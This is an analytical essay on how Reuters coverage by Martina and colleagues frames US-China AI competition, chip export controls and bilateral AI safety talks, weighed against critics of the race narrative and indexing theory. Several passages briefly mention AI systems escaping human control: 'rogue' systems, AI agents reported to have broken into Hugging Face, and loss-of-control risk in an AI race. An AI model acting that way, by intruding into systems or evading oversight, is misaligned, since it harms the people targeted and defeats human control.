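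Not every report on DeepSeek repeated the military allegation. In April 2026, Satter reported on a cable in which the State Department told American diplomats to warn other governments about Chinese companies copying US models through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Satter does not mention the military. In the report, DeepSeek is accused of theft, and the proposed remedy is a diplomatic campaign.

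Satter's story also relied on different evidence, a State Department cable that reporters had seen. The cable is firm proof of what the department told its diplomats to say, but not that the copying took place. In one passage on safety, it claims that the campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the copied models. The cable presents this as another complaint about China, and no one in the story suggests that the two countries might share an interest in preventing it.

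### The AI dialogue of 2026

Laurie Chen's reporting from Beijing is strong evidence that Reuters as a whole does not treat Chinese AI as a security problem, though a reader of these stories alone could reasonably conclude that it does.

On 13 May 2026, just before Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Chen reported that AI would be a leading topic of the talks and that China had proposed a formal dialogue. Researchers in the story warn of bioweapons and of "rogue" systems beyond human control. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggests a no-blame hotline for incidents that AI may have caused. Ng also says chips make such agreements difficult because one side sees AI as "a proliferation risk to be contained", while the other sees containment as an attack.

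Three days later, Martina, Brunnstrom and colleagues summed up the summit without mentioning a dialogue. Their article discusses AI almost entirely in terms of chip sales. They wrote that the meeting had produced no breakthrough on the H200, "likely to the relief of Republican and Democratic China hawks in Washington", which is their guess about how the hawks felt. The article describes the two countries as "locked in the contest that Trump inherited", though it also quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson and a professor in Beijing.

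The omission is partly excusable. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, after the article had appeared. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* called the discussion of AI and chips at the summit "surprisingly muted" and noted that Washington had issued no similar statement. Still, Reuters had already reported the Chinese proposal, and a sentence about it would have made clear that chips were not the only AI question between the two governments.

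No story about the dialogue credited to Martina was found from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Chen continued covering the subject. In September, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported a US proposal that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. Chen also mentions the hundreds of AI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who says the two countries must come together "or we're both going to lose". In the December H200 story, David Sacks had used "we lost" to mean a US defeat by China.

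Chen's July story also describes "an accelerating global AI race", then discusses how the rivals might manage shared dangers. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), an unsigned explainer, opens with "the race for AI supremacy" and soon turns to an AI system interfering with nuclear command. A reporter can therefore call the competition a race and still give safety a prominent place, but the chip stories that credit Martina do not discuss safety.

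The type of story probably explains much of this. When Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives* (Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom, 2026) gave AI half a sentence, as an area that both leaders had identified for cooperation. A day later, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for Axios that a new dialogue would meet by November, and CBS News put the agreement in its headline, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom may have filed too early to include it. But Hunnicutt had also contributed reporting to Chen's story in May, which covered a hotline and rogue systems, so the same Washington reporter worked on one story with much about AI's dangers and another that barely mentioned AI. Martina's own choices may matter too, but his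 Geneva article suggests that he covers risk and cooperation when they are the news of the day.

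## Critics of the race narrative and their opponents

Most critics of the AI race narrative target politicians and technology companies, and only one of those discussed here faults a Reuters story. Their arguments are still relevant to Martina's articles because they include views that do not appear there.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the broadest case against the race narrative in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but almost everyone who promotes the stronger version of the race story is in the West, and the story does not match how China describes or develops AI. In his view, the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly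 all mental work as well as people can, is mostly between American companies. He adds that many of those who warn of Chinese dominance stand to gain from the warning, through investments or looser rules.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors on a later paper, gives more of the evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state AGI project would need to do. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

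This is good evidence against a state-led Chinese race to AGI, but it does not show that Beijing sees no contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes President Xi telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. It also quotes a Chinese computer scientist who called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

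The stronger reply from supporters of export controls is that China's interest in AGI hardly matters. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress in January 2026 that chip sales would strengthen China's military. He could be right even if no Chinese leader ever pursues AGI, since an army can use ordinary models to fly drones or sort intelligence. It is harder to say how much the H200 would add, and Nvidia maintains that China's military has plenty of domestic chips. Martina's DeepSeek article and the H200 story are mostly about this military argument, so most of what they report would still hold if the AGI race were proven to be a fiction.

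### The critic who faulted a Reuters story

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that the report mentions AGI only a few times, always in the sections that recommend an American race. He compares the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

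The gap in the report's evidence weakens Helberg's case, because a hawkish commission had every reason to print whatever evidence it had. But a gap in one report cannot prove that China is not racing, and Lovely does not claim to be certain of that.

Lovely also complains that the quote went "unchallenged" into a 300-word Reuters story that far more people would read than the report, but he names no reporter. The version that fits his description, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, credits only Anna Tong, in San Francisco. A longer version under the same headline, by Tong and Martina (2024), adds several paragraphs from a commission briefing about cheap Chinese parcels and fentanyl. Martina probably contributed this trade material, so he seems not to have obtained the disputed quote, but it remained unchallenged in a story with his name on it.

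Both versions give readers some grounds for doubt. They describe the commission as "known for its hawkish policy proposals" and identify Helberg as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to militaries. But they quote no one outside the commission, and they do not mention that AI "as smart or smarter than humans" might be dangerous to build. Of the articles that credit Martina, this one comes closest to the race narrative the critics describe.

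The other critics blame different people. Transformer holds companies, investors and officials responsible, and it mentions newspapers partly as places where companies bought advertising space. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Abiri cites a Reuters report as evidence about Chinese regulation without criticizing it. None of these critics appears to mention Martina.

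### Race language as a case against regulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines what people use the idea of a race for, leaving aside whether the race is real. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Supporters had warned that the US would lose to China without the ban. Abiri argues that the same reasoning weakens international agreements, since no government will accept a binding limit that might make it lose the lead.

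Abiri argues that giving up oversight makes strategic sense only if the lead lasts, if regulation slows developers down, and if the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, he notes, so any lead is brief. He adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that AI without safeguards could help a country's enemies spread propaganda or make biological weapons.

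His point about brief leads is open to challenge. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, considers computing power the primary driver of AI's growth, according to Carnegie Mellon University. If he is right, an advantage in chips may last longer than one in software, because a rival can copy a training method much faster than it can build an advanced chip factory. The DeepSeek chief executive's complaint that chip bans were his company's real problem supports this view. But the narrow gap in performance weakens the claim that the controls have already held China back a great deal. Someone could also accept both arguments and want strict limits on chip exports together with strict safety rules at home.

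The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to the controls for a different reason. It argues that strict controls hurt the United States because lost sales leave American chipmakers with less money for research. Nvidia has likewise said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Both accept the race but disagree with the controls as a way to win it. Quoting either in the H200 story would have added a business perspective, but not a critic of the race itself.

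### The dangers of racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that AGI could bring enormous power but argue that racing for it would be a mistake. The United States might lose. A race might also start a war, because governments cannot measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, and a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall et al. worry most that people could lose control of the technology. A race favours whoever takes less care, because AGI is quicker to build without regard for safety.

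Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety, while a country in a close race cannot. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if Washington wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. It also requires China not to attack as it watches the United States pull ahead. Aschenbrenner is probably right that a close race is more dangerous than a comfortable lead, but he gives little reason to expect the leader to slow down.

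Other critics doubt that there is anything to win. An article in Lawfare points out that AI has no equivalent to the space race's clear end, a flag on the Moon. In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the writer Gwern asks what the US would do with a lead of a year or two before China caught up.

Some of these critics see export controls as part of the race. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American efforts to slow Chinese companies risk conflict and obstruct a global framework for AI safety. Rendall and colleagues mention the H200 approval as a sign that the US has not raced consistently, and they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. This suggests that selling the chips might give Beijing less reason to race. Nobody in the H200 story makes this argument, which may be wrong because the chips would also speed up Chinese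 development.

### Whether the omission is Martina's

An absence of cooperation in Martina's coverage could be his own habit or a feature of news coverage more broadly. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides a rough baseline. It uses 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000, a thousand from each region, came up in the same search but were mainly about something else, and served as a comparison.

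Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to summarize the moral of each article in a sentence, reduce that moral to a few keywords and assess the article's tone. People checked the keywords for 100 articles and found 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

North American articles emphasised risk, scepticism and greed more than articles from the other regions did, and progress, collaboration and cooperation less. They were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. Much of this difference was associated with a more negative tone overall. The models rated 33.1% of North American AI articles negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere, and 40.8% of the North American comparison articles. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in caution fell to 5.0 points. They conclude that the gap mostly reflects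 a negative style of news rather than a special worry about AI. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because, according to the printed instructions, the models had to assess how each story presented AI even when the story was mainly about something else.

On this evidence, a lack of any mention of cooperation in Martina's articles is roughly what one would expect from North American news. Piper and Pearman found the gap in caution whichever newspaper they left out, so no single outlet explains it. Only comparisons with other reports of the same events could show that the omission is Martina's own, and the comparisons for Geneva and the Beijing summit give conflicting results.

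The study is a limited baseline for Martina's coverage. Reuters is not among the 12 organisations, and the sample ends before the DeepSeek and H200 stories. The Chinese articles come from the South China Morning Post and the state-run China Daily, whose emphasis on cooperation may partly reflect the government's message. "Safety" and "security" both count as caution, so stories about chips for China's army and about losing control of AI could get the same label. "Competitiveness" was also among the words that North American articles stressed less, which fits poorly with the idea that the Western press is obsessed with the race.

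### Following the officials

In 1990, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett offered a more specific explanation: American journalists tend to match the range of views in their stories to the range that officials express. He tested this theory, called indexing, on The New York Times's coverage of US aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Critical opinions became less common in the paper once opposition in Congress faded, although polls showed that most Americans still opposed the aid.

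Applied to AI, the theory predicts that Martina's articles will mention shared dangers when officials are discussing them and leave them out when officials are arguing about chip licences.

| Article | What officials were discussing | Shared dangers or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Martina and Hunnicutt, May 2024 | Talks on AI risk | Both, with few details |
| Tong and Martina, November 2024 | A US programme to build AGI | Neither |
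| Martina and Nellis, June 2025 | DeepSeek's military ties and its chips | Neither |
| Freifeld and Alper, December 2025 | H200 sales | Neither |
| Martina and colleagues, May 2026 | The Beijing summit, including chips | No mention of the proposed AI dialogue |

The pattern fits indexing, but for most of these articles the subject alone would explain it equally well. The commission story is a more useful test because it concerns a plan to build AI at least as capable as people, and safety is plainly relevant to that. If coverage depended only on the subject, the story would probably mention danger. Neither the commission members Reuters quoted nor the reporters raised it, as indexing predicts.

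Even this case is ambiguous. Days before, Xi had met President Biden in Peru, where, according to Obsolete, he reportedly called for "more dialogue and cooperation" and described AI as a global challenge. Cooperation was therefore within the range of official views that week, though no official had yet applied it to the commission's plan. The summit article is ambiguous too. China had proposed a dialogue and Washington had said little about it, so the omission fits the theory only if American officials count for more than Chinese ones. Bennett was writing about American officials, but a theory this open to interpretation is hard to refute with five articles.

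Indexing also helps explain why Laurie Chen's story before the same summit included researchers' warnings, since the two presidents were about to discuss AI. Outside experts seem to get into these stories more easily once officials have raised the subject.

### Whether a reporter should go further

A reporter can reasonably defend following officials, because officials decide who gets the chips and readers need to know what they are arguing about. If a reporter gave equal space to a view that no one in power holds, readers might misjudge what is likely to happen. Choosing which outside critics to include would also let the reporter's own politics influence the story.

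Critics reply that repeating the officials' terms narrows what readers will consider, and that those terms are not neutral. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". If companies helped shape the official account, a reporter who keeps to it also passes on the companies' arguments.

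The defence works well for the H200 story, whose purpose was to report how Washington reacted to a decision. It works less well for the commission story, because Helberg made a factual claim about China, and checking a claim does not require quoting an outside critic. A sentence saying that the commission's report offered no evidence for his claim would have been enough. Martina and Nellis included a similar sentence seven months later, saying that Reuters could not verify the official's data on DeepSeek and the Chinese military.
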